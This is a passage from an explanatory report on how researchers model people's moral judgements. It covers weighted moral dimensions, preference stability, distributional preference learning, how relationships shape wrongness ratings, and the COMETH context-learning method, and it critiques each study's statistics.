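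The scoring instructions are meant to separate each principle from overall wrongness. The instructions for abuse of power, included in Over and Greenberg's full *Research Report*, give the example of someone who poisons a neighbour's pet out of spite. The correct score is 0 out of 10 because the act is cruel but the poisoner has no power over the neighbour. Such instructions make the scores less likely to reflect the overall verdict, although a language model could still rate an act as more dishonest because most people condemn it.

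Each participant rated about 130 scenarios from 0 ("not at all immoral") to 5 ("extremely immoral"). Over and Greenberg then fitted a linear regression to each person's ratings, so the weighted total predicts the rating directly, without the verdict model's logistic curve. They didn't allow negative weights, reasoning that nobody thinks an act is better because it causes more suffering. After each fit, they dropped every principle with a zero or negative weight and refitted the rest, until only positive weights remained.

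This rule makes sense for a list of wrongs, but it can hardly account for excuses. On average, participants gave about 0 to a grandparent who tells a gap-toothed child that they have the most beautiful smile in the world, 1 to a parent who says a dead pet ran away, and 5 to someone who lies to their spouse throughout a year-long affair. The first two people lie out of kindness, which has no dimension of its own. Unless the dimension for overall harm and benefit captures that kindness, the model can predict a low rating only if the lie's dishonesty score is low.

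Over and Greenberg cut the list to 15 by removing principles that were vague, added little accuracy or helped to predict very few people's judgements. They dropped the Golden Rule because it was too vague, Kant's rule against using people merely as means because it didn't improve the predictions, and physical pain because it rarely added anything to the other principles. The final list is a set of useful predictors, so a principle's absence doesn't mean that people are indifferent to it. The 15 are abuse of power, authority, Christianity, dishonesty, emotional pain, harm to the vulnerable, impurity, inequality, loyalty, prejudice, property rights, social contract, social taboos, unfairness and utilitarianism.

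To test the models, Over and Greenberg held back some of each person's ratings. With the 15 dimensions, the median R² was 0.47, so the model explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. The mean was 0.38, so some people were much harder to predict than others. Both figures may be slightly too high for new people, because Over and Greenberg used the same participants' data to decide which dimensions to keep.

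### What a zero weight means

More than half of the participants had positive weights on eight or fewer dimensions, about 90% had ten or fewer, and nobody had more than 13. Dishonesty most often had a positive weight, for 86% of participants. Over and Greenberg conclude that people often rely on different principles, but they warn that a zero weight doesn't prove that a person is indifferent to that dimension. Someone who cares about loyalty may get a zero for it if dishonesty and unfairness already account for their ratings of betrayals.

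Chance also affects which dimensions are kept. If a dimension makes no difference to a person's ratings, its estimated weight will be slightly positive about as often as slightly negative, and the procedure removes only the negative ones. Two people with identical values could therefore be left with different sets of eight dimensions.

Better evidence that people's weights differ comes from cases where the weights predict a large disagreement. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* (Over, 2025) describes one in which a car kills someone's dog and the owner, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. The two most common ratings were 5, given by 26% of the 118 people who rated the scenario, and 0, given by 8%. The average was 4.2 among the 45 people with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 people with zero on both. Their ratings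 of this scenario may have influenced those weights, but one rating among about 130 can't explain much of a gap this large.

Such disagreement was common. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged about 1.2 across scenarios, compared with 1.46 if people had spread their answers evenly over the whole scale. In 77% of scenarios, at least one person chose 0 and at least one chose 5. Some of these extreme ratings are probably slips. For example, only one of 130 people rated the false promise to repay a loan 0, and the next lowest rating was 1.2.

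### Comparison with Moral Foundations Theory

Over and Greenberg also fitted each person's ratings using seven concerns from Moral Foundations Theory: care, equality, loyalty, authority, ownership, sanctity and liberty. They left out two others, proportionality and honour, because their scenarios couldn't distinguish them well enough. The theory's founders started from existing ideas and observations and wanted a framework that would apply across cultures. Over and Greenberg wanted to predict judgements in the United States, and say they weren't trying to produce a better theory.

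The two lists overlap on loyalty, authority and property, but dishonesty has no foundation of its own among the seven. In Clearer Thinking's list, more participants had a positive weight on dishonesty than on any other dimension. A researcher who scored advice letters only on the seven foundations would have to score the lie about the sister's novel under another heading.

The theory's best-known claim about American politics is that progressives mostly value care and equality, while conservatives give the other foundations more weight than progressives do. The fitted weights largely agreed, except that a higher weight on liberty was also associated with progressive views. Over and Greenberg suspect that their liberty scenarios were mostly about the domination of vulnerable groups, which concerns progressives, rather than government interference, which concerns conservatives. The weight on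 "liberty" therefore depends on which kinds of liberty the cases involve. Among the 15 dimensions, the weight on Christianity correlated most strongly with conservatism (0.39), and the weight on prejudice with progressivism (0.31). These comparisons don't show which list predicts moral judgements better.

### Predicting individual commenters

Predicting individuals is harder on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA). Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters. They trained models to predict a commenter's verdict from the post and information about the commenter, such as their other comments. When the same posts could appear in both the training and test data, five methods predicted 84% to 86% of verdicts correctly. On posts absent from the training data, accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%. About 71% of verdicts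 were "not the asshole", so always predicting that verdict would have been about as accurate.

Most methods stayed accurate for new commenters when the posts had appeared in training. The models had apparently learned how the crowd judged particular posts, but little about individual commenters' values that would carry over to new posts. This doesn't show that commenters lack consistent weights, because the models worked from general representations of text and had no scores for dishonesty or harm.

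### Whether one person's weights hold still

Clearer Thinking's models leave about half the variation in a typical person's ratings unexplained. Some of the unexplained half may come from considerations missing from the list, and some from people rating inconsistently. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once to measure that inconsistency.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependants and past crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in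 the first study and 52 in the second.

When almost everyone agreed on a case, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer around 10% to 18% of the time. For the four cases that clearly divided participants, the averages were between 10% and 14%. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will differ 24% of the time. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated case at least once.

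Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People also changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. The basic model predicts this even for someone whose weights never change, because either answer is likely when the totals are close, so a changed answer is not evidence of a changed weight.

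To look for changes in the weights, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then measured how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| An imaginary person who always follows one rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

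Models of the same person from different sessions agreed with each other only six or seven percentage points more than models of different people did. The comparison is uneven because each model in the first row had at most 60 answers to learn from, while those in the second row used all of a person's sessions, so the first row contains more estimation error. The imaginary person is also too strict a standard, since someone with fixed weights who sometimes wavers over close calls would score below 88% too. The gap between the first and third rows therefore doesn't establish that anyone's weights changed.

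*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Agreement between a person's models also fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random wavering should be no worse after ten days than after one, so this suggests that some people's weights drift.

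Some participants came to rely more on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what they really thought. A researcher would have reason to prefer the later weights only in the second case, and can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

### What pooling does to a weight

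Differences between people can also look like changes in a weight. Suppose half the judges on a forum give harm a weight of 3 and the other half give it no weight. The baseline b is 0, so judges who ignore harm are equally likely to blame or acquit. A researcher who sees only the combined verdicts can calculate the weight that would produce the percentage blamed.

| Harm score | Blame from judges with weight 3 | Blame from judges with weight 0 | Combined | Apparent weight per unit |
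|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 50% | 54% | 1.49 |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 50% | 75% | 0.37 |

The average weight is 1.5, but the apparent weight is only 0.98 for one unit of harm and 0.55 per unit for two. No judge's weight has changed. The apparent weight falls because the judges who care about harm already blame almost everyone at one unit, so a second unit can barely increase how often they assign blame. A researcher who compared minor quarrels with serious ones could easily mistake this for evidence that context changes the weight of harm.

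Pooling can also produce an exchange rate that no judge uses. If all these judges give dishonesty a weight of 1, half of them count harm three times as heavily as dishonesty and the other half ignore harm. As a group, they blame 73% of posters for one unit of either harm or dishonesty alone, so the two seem to count equally.

Fitting each judge separately would reveal the two groups, as would a model that lets weights vary around a group average, if it allows for two separate groups. Both methods require data on which verdicts came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous yes-or-no answers to a question can't show how much of the disagreement is lasting and how much is noise. Repeated answers from the same people make it possible to separate the two.

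In the example, two randomly chosen judges disagree about a case with one unit of harm 40% of the time, and they would disagree just as often if everyone had a harm weight of 0.98. But if each judge answered twice, independently, judges with the same weight would contradict themselves 40% of the time, while the judges in the example would do so only 30% of the time. The gap between how often judges disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures the lasting differences between judges. AITA's usernames let researchers link a commenter's verdicts on different posts, but getting a second independent verdict on the same post would normally require a survey.

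Saravanan and colleagues add that a forced choice can hide people who have no view either way. Researchers can count them by letting people abstain, which AITA's INFO label partly allows.

### Learning a spread of values

Even when researchers don't know what divides the judges, they can try to detect the division. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) propose a method for this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data given to the model, including who the judge was, what instructions they followed and random error.

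Siththaranjan and colleagues first show that, with hidden context, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranks options by how often they win on average, if every pair is compared equally often. This ranking matches a voting rule called the Borda count and ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose six judges in ten think the kind lie about the novel is worse than the cruel truth by 1 point, and the other four think the truth is worse by 5 points. The lie is judged worse in 60% of comparisons, but the truth is worse by 1.4 points on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Ratings such as Clearer Thinking's avoid this problem if people use the scale in the same way, because they record strength as well as direction.

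Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability that people prefer a to b is:

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If option a's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, people prefer a 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they prefer it only 64% of the time. The model can learn that an option has a wide spread when it often loses to options with low means and often beats options with high ones. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed values instead of assuming a normal distribution.

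A measure called r² summarises the result for a whole dataset. It divides the variance of the options' means by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an option. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average option has a variance of 1, r² is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A low value suggests that something missing from the data affects people's answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses where they knew the hidden context. In half of the data, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The models weren't told which criterion applied.

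| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined data, so the method detected the mixture. But an r² of 0.53 came from a mixture in one version and from a single instruction in the other, so there is no general threshold below which a dataset must contain hidden context. Researchers need a comparable dataset to judge a value against.

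The spread can also be used to make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. When they used the fixed-values version and scored each response near the bottom of its range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the work, presents detection as the method's main use, since a wide spread shows researchers where to examine their data more closely.

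For advice-column judgements, a wide spread would identify letters where something other than the dimension scores affects the verdict. It wouldn't show whether the judges had different values, had different relationships in mind or were unsure.

### Later methods

The size of the spread is also hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling all the means and standard deviations, or adding the same number to every mean, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Neither change affects r², but a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning until something fixes the scale.

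Fang and colleagues fix it by adding two yes-or-no labels for each option, showing whether its value is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds for wrongness are 1 and 2, and 84% of judges place an act above the first and 50% above the second. If the judgements follow a normal distribution, the mean must be 2, because half the judges are on each side of 2. The standard deviation must be about 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. Questions such as "Is this at least slightly wrong?" and "Is this seriously wrong?" could provide these labels for letters. In tests on existing preference datasets, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models and language models, and their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried.

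Other researchers have tried to model the differences between people directly. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable for each user instead of averaging over all users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a single model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden group, and lets each group's share depend on the prompt.

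A system that must act the same way for everyone still needs a rule for combining people's values. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the best choice is the average reward across user types, and that learning this average requires extra information about who gave each answer. Even a little of this information improves the result.

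## How the relationship between two people changes judgements of wrongness

People bring different dilemmas to r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) about mothers, partners and strangers, so the forum's condemnation rates can't show whether people judge the same act more harshly in one relationship than in another. Researchers can test this by describing one act and changing only who does it to whom. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) did this for ten relationships in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. Their results suggest that the weight on neglecting someone depends on the relationship, and that researchers can estimate this weight by asking other people what each relationship is for.

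### Relationship Regulation Theory

Rai and Fiske (2011) argue in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* that people judge an act by the obligations of the relationship in which it happens. Their Relationship Regulation Theory has four motives. Unity means looking after members of one's group according to need. Hierarchy means that subordinates show respect and superiors lead and protect. Equality means balanced favours and an equal say, and proportionality means rewards that match contributions. A pupil who orders a classmate about violates equality, but a teacher who gives the same orders is acting within a hierarchy.

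The strongest form of Rai and Fiske's theory is that no act is right or wrong apart from a relationship. If so, harm and deceit would have no general weights, only a separate weight in each kind of relationship. Rai and Fiske contrast this with the view that people have general standards, which family ties and social pressure distort. Verdicts would differ between relationships under either view, so such differences can't show which is right.

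In *Wrongness in different relationships*, Simpson, Laham and Fiske (2016) tested some of the theory's predictions with 24 wrongs, such as mocking someone's weight or being slow to return a borrowed item. In the first study, 93 Americans rated how wrong each would be between siblings, between a student and a professor, between housemates, and between a customer and a salesperson. As predicted, they judged unkindness and disloyalty most wrong between siblings, unfairness least wrong between siblings, and disrespect most wrong when a student showed it to a professor.

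The effects shrank when each of 254 new participants saw only one relationship, or none. The relationship accounted for 6% of the relevant variation in judgements of disloyalty, down from 54%. Its effect on judgements of unkindness disappeared. Part of the drop occurs because the 54% figure excludes stable differences between participants and the 6% figure includes them. People who rate four versions of an act side by side may also guess that the relationship is supposed to matter.

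A third study used new wrongs, including physical ones such as putting a pin on someone's chair. This time, participants judged wrongs against care to be least serious when they happened between siblings. Simpson and colleagues suggest that people treat physical and emotional harm differently. If so, a model with one weight for all harm between siblings would be inaccurate for both kinds.

### Three groups of people

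Earp and colleagues avoided side-by-side comparisons by using separate groups to rate the relationships, the acts and the wrongness. They began with four functions that a relationship can serve:

- care, or giving help according to need without expecting a return
- reciprocity, or coordinating behaviour between equals
- hierarchy, or coordinating behaviour between people with unequal authority
- mating, or finding and keeping sexual partners.

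The first group was 423 Americans, representative of the country in age, race and gender. They imagined the best possible version of each of 20 relationships and rated how far it should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). Earp and colleagues call the resulting expectations relational norms. The table gives the average ratings for three relationships.

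| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |

(The hierarchy figure for romantic partners follows from their other three ratings and the average of all four.)

Participants expected housemates above all to deal with each other as equals, and thought they owed each other only a little care. For a parent and a child under 18, participants strongly expected care and strongly rejected mating, and the four ratings were further apart than for any other relationship. When the researchers grouped relationships with similar norms, they placed parents and young children with teachers and students and with bosses and employees, and housemates with customers and sellers.

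Individual ratings varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of the care ratings for housemates was 44, so some people expected no care at all and others expected a great deal. Women expected slightly more care than men across relationships, and the gap was widest for housemates.

The second group was 15 trained judges from the researchers' lab and colleagues. They rated how much each of 86 acts would weaken or strengthen each function. They did not know the relationship and were told to ignore whether the act was wrong. The researchers then chose 12 of these acts, three that clearly weakened each function. Walking away from someone who is crying, for example, scored −88 for care and −40 for mating. These ratings serve as dimension scores fixed before anyone gave a verdict.

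The verdicts came from the third group, 1,320 other Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of ten relationships with distinctive norms and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong each of the 12 acts would be in that relationship. One question was about someone who keeps checking their phone while their romantic partner tells a sad story. Another was about an employee who refuses a reasonable order.

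### How well the norms predicted the verdicts

The first group's norms predicted the third group's judgements. The main statistical model explained 63% of the variance in mean wrongness, but it also included how likely people thought each act was in real life and how far the act's effects were confined to one function. Norms alone explained 30%, and likelihood alone 8%.

Earp and colleagues also report that the coefficient on norms was more than 80 times as large as the one on likelihood. This ratio has no clear meaning because the two are in different units. The coefficient on norms is about 16. If norms were measured on a 200-point scale, a coefficient that large would give values far beyond the top of the wrongness scale, so the norms must have been on some other scale in this model.

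Some of the predictive success was also easy to achieve. Outside romantic relationships, people mostly reject mating as a function of the relationship, and they see little wrong in refusing sex. A model can predict this without any information about how care differs between housemates and friends.

In a second, more direct analysis of differences between relationships, the researchers compared each pair on the full spread of norm ratings, not just the averages. The distance between two relationships on a function such as care is the largest gap, anywhere on the scale, between the shares of people who gave a rating at or below the same point. For example, if 80% of people rated care at 50 or below for housemates and 30% did so for siblings, the gap at 50 would be 0.5. The researchers averaged the distances over the four functions, then did the same with the judgements of wrongness.

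Pairs of relationships with similar norms tended to have similar judgements, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. The p-value of 0.003 is probably too low because the pairs aren't independent. The ten relationships make 45 pairs, and each relationship appears in nine of them.

The correlation varied by function. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) gives revised figures of 0.50 for care, 0.69 for mating, 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity. It also corrects a sentence that reversed the effect of an act's focus. The corrected finding is that people judged acts that weakened several functions at once more harshly. The corrections don't change the overall correlation or the 63%.

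Reciprocity may have failed because its definition combined keeping track of who owes what, as strangers and business partners do, with responding to each other's needs as they arise, as friends and romantic partners do. Housemates and romantic partners have almost the same reciprocity rating, although many people would find it odd for a couple to bill each other for favours. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) replace reciprocity with "transaction", which covers only keeping track of who owes what, and note that friends and romantic partners often avoid it. Any model of advice letters could have the same problem. If raters use one score for two considerations, its fitted weight may describe neither.

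### Closeness, interdependence and kinship

A further 85 people rated how close and how interdependent the people in each of the ten relationships should be, to test the simpler explanation that people judge wrongs more harshly between those who are close. Neither rating significantly predicted average wrongness, and nor did genetic relatedness. The model with norms explained 69% of the variance, while the models with closeness, interdependence and relatedness each explained 44%, probably because of other predictors that those three models shared.

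The comparison gives norms an unfair advantage, though. Each relationship has only one number for closeness, which applies equally to ignoring someone's tears and refusing an order. It has four numbers for norms, and the model uses the one that matches the act. A fairer test would let closeness matter more for some kinds of act than for others.

The researchers also fitted norms together with all three rival predictors. Each additional point on the norm scale then went with 0.10 to 0.15 more points of wrongness, assuming the norms were on their original scale, as the size of these numbers suggests. The care norms of housemates and romantic partners differ by 67 points, so the same neglect would be judged about 7 to 10 points more wrong between partners on a 100-point scale, which is a real but not enormous difference.

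### A weight that depends on the relationship

In the notation of the basic model, the result for care suggests a rule of this form:

w(r) = α + βn(r)

Here w(r) is the weight on neglected care in relationship r, and n(r) is how much care other people say the relationship should provide. α is the weight when n(r) is 0, and β is how much the weight rises with each one-point increase in n(r).

This example uses invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.01 for β, a baseline b of −1, and a dishonesty weight of 1.5 in every relationship. The norm of 25 for housemates comes from the survey, and the norm of 90 for a parent and child is an assumption in line with "strongly positive".

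| | Housemates | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| Care norm | 25 | 90 |
| Weight on neglected care | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| P(at fault), one unit of neglect | 51% | 67% |
| P(at fault), one unit of dishonesty | 62% | 62% |
| Neglect that offsets one unit of dishonesty | 1.4 units | 0.9 units |

Judges with these weights would blame a housemate more for a lie than for neglect, but a parent more for neglect.

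The rule would also require less data. Fitting a separate care weight for each of 20 relationships means estimating 20 numbers, while the rule requires estimating only two, α and β, and running a survey. It could also predict the weight for a relationship that rarely appears in letters. A researcher could test the rule by fitting α and β to posts about some relationships and predicting the verdicts on others.

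However, the norms measured in the survey are close to the judgements of wrongness they predict, because saying that parents should provide care is nearly the same as saying that it is wrong for them not to. The norms are therefore useful for prediction, but they don't explain why people expect more of parents.

Like the forum data, the experiment also has the problem that the relationship may change the harm as well as the weight. The judges gave each act one set of scores for all relationships, but walking away from a crying child may do more harm than walking away from a crying housemate, who can phone a friend.

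### Praise and competing duties

Earp and colleagues chose everyday acts and told participants that none would be as extreme as murder, so the results may not apply to grave wrongs. They asked only about wrongness, and none of their questions involved a conflict between duties.

McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, studied both praise and competing duties. In one of their stories, Bella gives up her subway seat to an injured woman, who is either a stranger or a sister she hasn't spoken to in years. Participants first rated how strongly Bella was obliged to help, then learned what she did and rated her character. They thought she had a stronger obligation to her sister but thought slightly better of her for helping the stranger.

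The result reversed when both women needed the seat. Participants thought worse of Bella if she helped the stranger instead of her sister, and the difference was about twice as large as before. It was larger among people who saw a bigger gap between her obligations to the two women. McManus and colleagues found no such link when only one woman needed the seat.

A model that scored only whether Bella helped family would therefore need a negative weight in one situation and a positive weight in the other. Scoring whether she neglected a relative in need would avoid this, since she neglects nobody when only the stranger needs help. But advice letters often leave out options the writer didn't consider, so raters may not know whether anyone else needed help.

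In a second experiment, differences in obligation were better predicted by what participants assumed about the relationship, such as its closeness, than by genetic relatedness. Closeness may thus matter for duties to help, even though it didn't predict wrongness across Earp and colleagues' 12 acts. But Bella chooses between two people with claims to the same kind of help, so her case doesn't show how much dishonesty people would accept to protect a sister's feelings, which is the trade-off in the letter about the novel.

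### The same question in China

Relational norms can vary between cultures. Earp and colleagues cite earlier research in which American wives felt that a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives felt the reverse. A care function measured in the United States might therefore predict Egyptian verdicts poorly.

In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked each of 454 Chinese participants to imagine being wronged by either a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. In one scenario, the participant does 80% of a job and receives half the pay. Average wrongness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, ranged from 4.86 for parents to 5.50 for salespeople, and only those two relationships differed significantly from each other. The relationship accounted for about 5.5% of the variance, close to what Simpson and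 colleagues found for disloyalty when each American participant saw a single relationship.

People may simply be readier to forgive their parents, in which case that result reflects only a change in the baseline b. A second study, with 236 Chinese students, suggests that the relationship also affects the weights. The students thought unfairness less wrong from parents (4.76) than from salespeople (5.29), but disloyalty more wrong from parents (5.36) than from salespeople (4.83). A change in the baseline alone would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

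The students also rated unkindness lowest when it came from parents, although American norms for parents and young children would suggest the opposite. This doesn't directly contradict those norms, because the students were adults judging their own parents, and Ding and colleagues didn't measure what anyone expected of each relationship. Their work supports the general claim that relationships affect judgements, but it doesn't test whether norms predict those effects.

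The third study compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. Ding and colleagues report that the Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, and parents more leniently, so the relationship affected the Chinese participants' judgements more. The details are uncertain because the paper gives the same confidence interval for different comparisons in the second and third studies, although the scale had changed from 7 points to 100. It also describes the third study as if each participant saw only one relationship, but participants rated all four.

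A proper test would measure norms and verdicts in the same country. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable way to do this, which is to survey a representative sample of a population about its norms and then use the answers to predict the judgements of other people from that population. For AITA, the norms survey would have to sample the forum's own users, who are younger and more often male than the Americans who supplied the existing norms.

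## Learning the contexts from the judgements themselves

Earp and colleagues chose their ten relationships before anyone gave a verdict. Advice letters also differ in many other ways that could matter, and nobody has a full list. In *Morality Is Contextual*, Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025) therefore try to learn the contexts from the verdicts. Their program, COMETH, groups scenarios that people judged alike, then looks for features that the scenarios in each group share.

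### From verdicts to contexts

The 300 scenarios cover six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to comfort someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and joining an illegal protest. Each act has 50 versions, which the researchers wrote with help from GPT-4. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support". Each person saw 50 scenarios, so about 17 people judged each one.

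COMETH processes the scenarios in five steps.

1. Identify the act. A language model reduces each scenario to a short phrase, such as "performs euthanasia", and an algorithm groups similar phrases. The remaining steps treat each act separately.
2. Place the scenario. The program compares the split between blame, neutral and support with the average split in each existing context. The scenario joins the closest context, or starts a new one if even the closest differs by more than 0.12.
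3. Merge contexts. After each addition, the program compares every pair of contexts and combines any pair that differs by less than 0.03, on a related measure that takes account of their sizes.
4. Name the features. A language model reads the finished contexts side by side and lists five short features for each, avoiding moral words. It then marks every feature as present or absent in every scenario.
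5. Fit the weights. The program learns how much each feature should count when it uses the features alone to assign a scenario to a context. Its predicted verdict is the most common one in that context.

The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer about the new scenario, q is the share who gave that answer in the existing context, and the sum covers the three answers. D is 0 when the two splits are identical and grows as they become more different.

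In the scenario that Morlat and colleagues follow through the program, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The recorded shares are 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support, which correspond to 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17. The scenario belongs to a context with average shares of 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%. The divergence between the two sets of shares is about 0.06, well within the limit. If 10 people had blamed the farmer and 3 had supported him, the divergence would have been about 0.87, too high for the scenario to join that context.

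The program then has to find the same context without using the verdicts. The farmer's features include "armed attacker", "late night" and "farmer's property". From these, the program scores the five contexts for this act at 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69. The first context scores highest and is the correct one, so the program predicts "support", in line with the majority. But the margin was narrow, since the scores convert to probabilities of only 38% for the first context and 28% for the fourth.

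These fitted weights differ from the weights on moral dimensions. A large weight on "armed attacker" means that the feature helps to tell the contexts apart, not that it pushes the verdict by a certain amount. Within a context, COMETH has no weights and predicts the same verdict for every scenario, so it doesn't estimate w(c), the weights in a given context.

### How well the program predicts verdicts

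Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models directly for a verdict. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and the larger Qwen 80B.

The 30% is calculated over all answers, including many that the researchers couldn't read as any of the three verdicts. Llama had the most unreadable answers, between 20% and 55% depending on the prompt. The detailed results for direct prompting average 44%, but they seem to count unreadable answers as correct. With one prompt, for example, Llama scores 100% on euthanasia although none of its answers were readable. Subtracting the unreadable answers brings the average to 30%.

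The comparison is cleaner for Qwen because all its answers were readable. The table shows how often each method matched the majority, averaged over the prompts.

| Act | Asking Qwen directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to comfort | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
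| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH is better overall, by 14 percentage points, but worse on both kinds of lie, the acts most like those in advice letters. Its accuracy on lies, 31% and 35%, is about what guessing among three verdicts would achieve. The breakdown by act may contain an error, since Morlat and colleagues describe stealing as one of the harder acts to predict, which doesn't fit their figures. But accuracy was also lowest on lies in a separate test that used features people wrote by hand.

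Other language models have agreed with people more than 30% of the time. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas from the collection that inspired COMETH's scenarios. Agreement with people on the unaltered dilemmas ranged from 35% to 65% for the best-aligned model from each of six developers. The test covered only 20 dilemmas and asked which of two actions to take, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 30% is a low standard.

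### Do the contexts explain anything?

COMETH puts scenarios in the same context because people judged them alike, so the contexts can't explain why people judged them alike. The difference in verdicts between contexts isn't a discovery either, because the grouping produced it. Statisticians call this circularity "double dipping", which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes a clustering algorithm that splits observations from a single bell curve into two groups. An ordinary test can then find a significant difference between the groups, even though the algorithm created it.

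Two cases can fall into different contexts even when the weights stay the same. In the basic model's example, judges with fixed weights blame 27% of people who neither lie nor do harm and 82% of those who do both. The divergence between these cases is about 0.66, so COMETH would put them in separate contexts.

Some of COMETH's contexts may also be accidents of who happened to answer. Morlat and colleagues chose the limits of 0.12 and 0.03 by testing the program on artificial data, where it correctly recovered five different splits. Each artificial scenario had 1,000 judgements, but the real ones have about 17. With so few, a scenario whose true split exactly matches an existing context will still exceed the 0.12 limit about 13% of the time. The merging step usually won't correct this if the existing context is large, because the merging measure will be about half the divergence, or at least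 0.06, which is above the 0.03 limit.

The method has to be tested by how well it predicts verdicts on new scenarios. If features such as "armed attacker" predict those verdicts, they are evidence about how people judge, however the researchers found them. For each act, Morlat and colleagues fitted the feature weights to 48 of the 50 scenarios, predicted the verdicts on the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. Fitting the weights greatly improved agreement with the majority, which was only 17% to 40% without it, depending on the model and prompt.

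But the rest of the program had apparently already used the scenarios they set aside. As the researchers describe the procedure, COMETH formed the contexts from the verdicts on all 50 scenarios, and the language model read all 50, sorted by context, before it named the features. Some of the features for stealing, such as "login credentials" and "firewood from neighbor", are so specific that they may describe a single scenario. A feature written to describe a scenario's own context reveals part of the answer. A clean test would set scenarios aside before the first step, and would probably show less than 60% agreement.

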